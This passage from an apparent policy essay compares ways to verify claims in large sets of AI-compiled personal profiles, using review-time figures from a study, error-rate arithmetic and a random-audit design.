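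| Crime, health, sexuality, religion and other sensitive matters | Ask the person and check the evidence | Leave it out, unless strong public evidence supports it and it is relevant to a public role |
| Views and motives | Ask the person | Quote their published words with a date, or leave it out |
| Jobs, dates, publications and other ordinary facts | Link to a source and have someone independent check it | Publish it if it passes the check |

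The exception for strong public evidence prevents people from hiding a relevant conviction by not answering. It should also apply if they deny the conviction. The independent reviewer would check whether the source supports the claim and whether it is about the right person, not someone with the same name.

Arvan and colleagues provide some evidence on how long such checks take. Their AI system collected 507 findings about ten medical researchers, with links to sources, and two staff members independently reviewed each finding. A review of one researcher's findings took a median of 14 minutes. Staff estimated that compiling such a record by hand took about 15 hours.

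Both reviewers accepted or edited 81.7% of the findings. At least one reviewer rejected each of the other 93. The main problem was poor sourcing, with 33 weak sources, eight missing ones and four bad links. Another 22 findings described ordinary activities as achievements or claimed more than the evidence showed, and 16 gave a researcher credit for a grant or result in which they played only a minor part. A simple program could have flagged every rejected finding that had no source, leaving staff more time for questions of judgement.

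At the reviewers' pace, checking a profile of 25 claims would take about eight minutes, or about 1,300 hours for all 10,000 profiles. Contacting everyone at the pace of Cooper's team would take 785 hours and produce answers from perhaps a fifth of them. Checking takes longer, but it covers everyone, including people who have died. However, the study doesn't show how many false claims the reviewers missed. The reviewers disagreed about whether to reject 62 of the findings, and nobody asked the ten researchers whether their records were right, which Arvan and colleagues list as future work.

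Suppose two of the 25 claims in each profile are sensitive or about the person's views, and all claims start with a 2% error rate. The 10,000 profiles then contain 400 false claims of these two kinds. Asking everyone to confirm a whole profile would leave about 330 of them. The tiered design would leave about 17, all in the profiles of people who responded but missed the errors. If the company also published every such claim that passed a source check about people who did not respond, about 96 would remain. With the exception for public evidence, the real figure would be between 17 and 96.

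Accuracy improves less for the other 23 claims. If the independent check removes three-quarters of the errors, about 1,090 profiles will still contain a false ordinary fact. If it removes only half, about 2,060 will. The tiered design is worse for these people, so the company should show everyone it can reach the full text, even if it asks questions about only two claims, and accept corrections from anyone with evidence. The design is also worse for readers, because the company would leave out many true statements about people who didn't answer.

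Random audits would show whether the independent check was working. Reviewing 400 random profiles would take about 50 hours and estimate the share with errors to within about three percentage points. The sample doesn't need to be much larger for a million profiles than for 10,000, so audits are especially useful to large publishers. The company should draw half the sample from people with little public record, because their error rate could be high even if the overall rate is low. If the audit found too many errors in one group, the company could withdraw that group's profiles until it had rechecked them.

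Checking every claim in a million profiles by hand would take about 130,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 70 full-time staff. A company unwilling to pay for that could have a separate AI model check most ordinary facts, while staff check sensitive claims and audit the model's decisions. It could also publish fewer profiles.

A chatbot or search summary can't wait for people to reply, so it would have to treat almost everyone as silent. It could still follow the rules for silence by stating ordinary facts only with a source, quoting people instead of summarising their views, and leaving out accusations that lack strong public evidence. Under those rules, ChatGPT would have had no basis for calling Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer, and OpenAI would not have needed to contact him to establish that.
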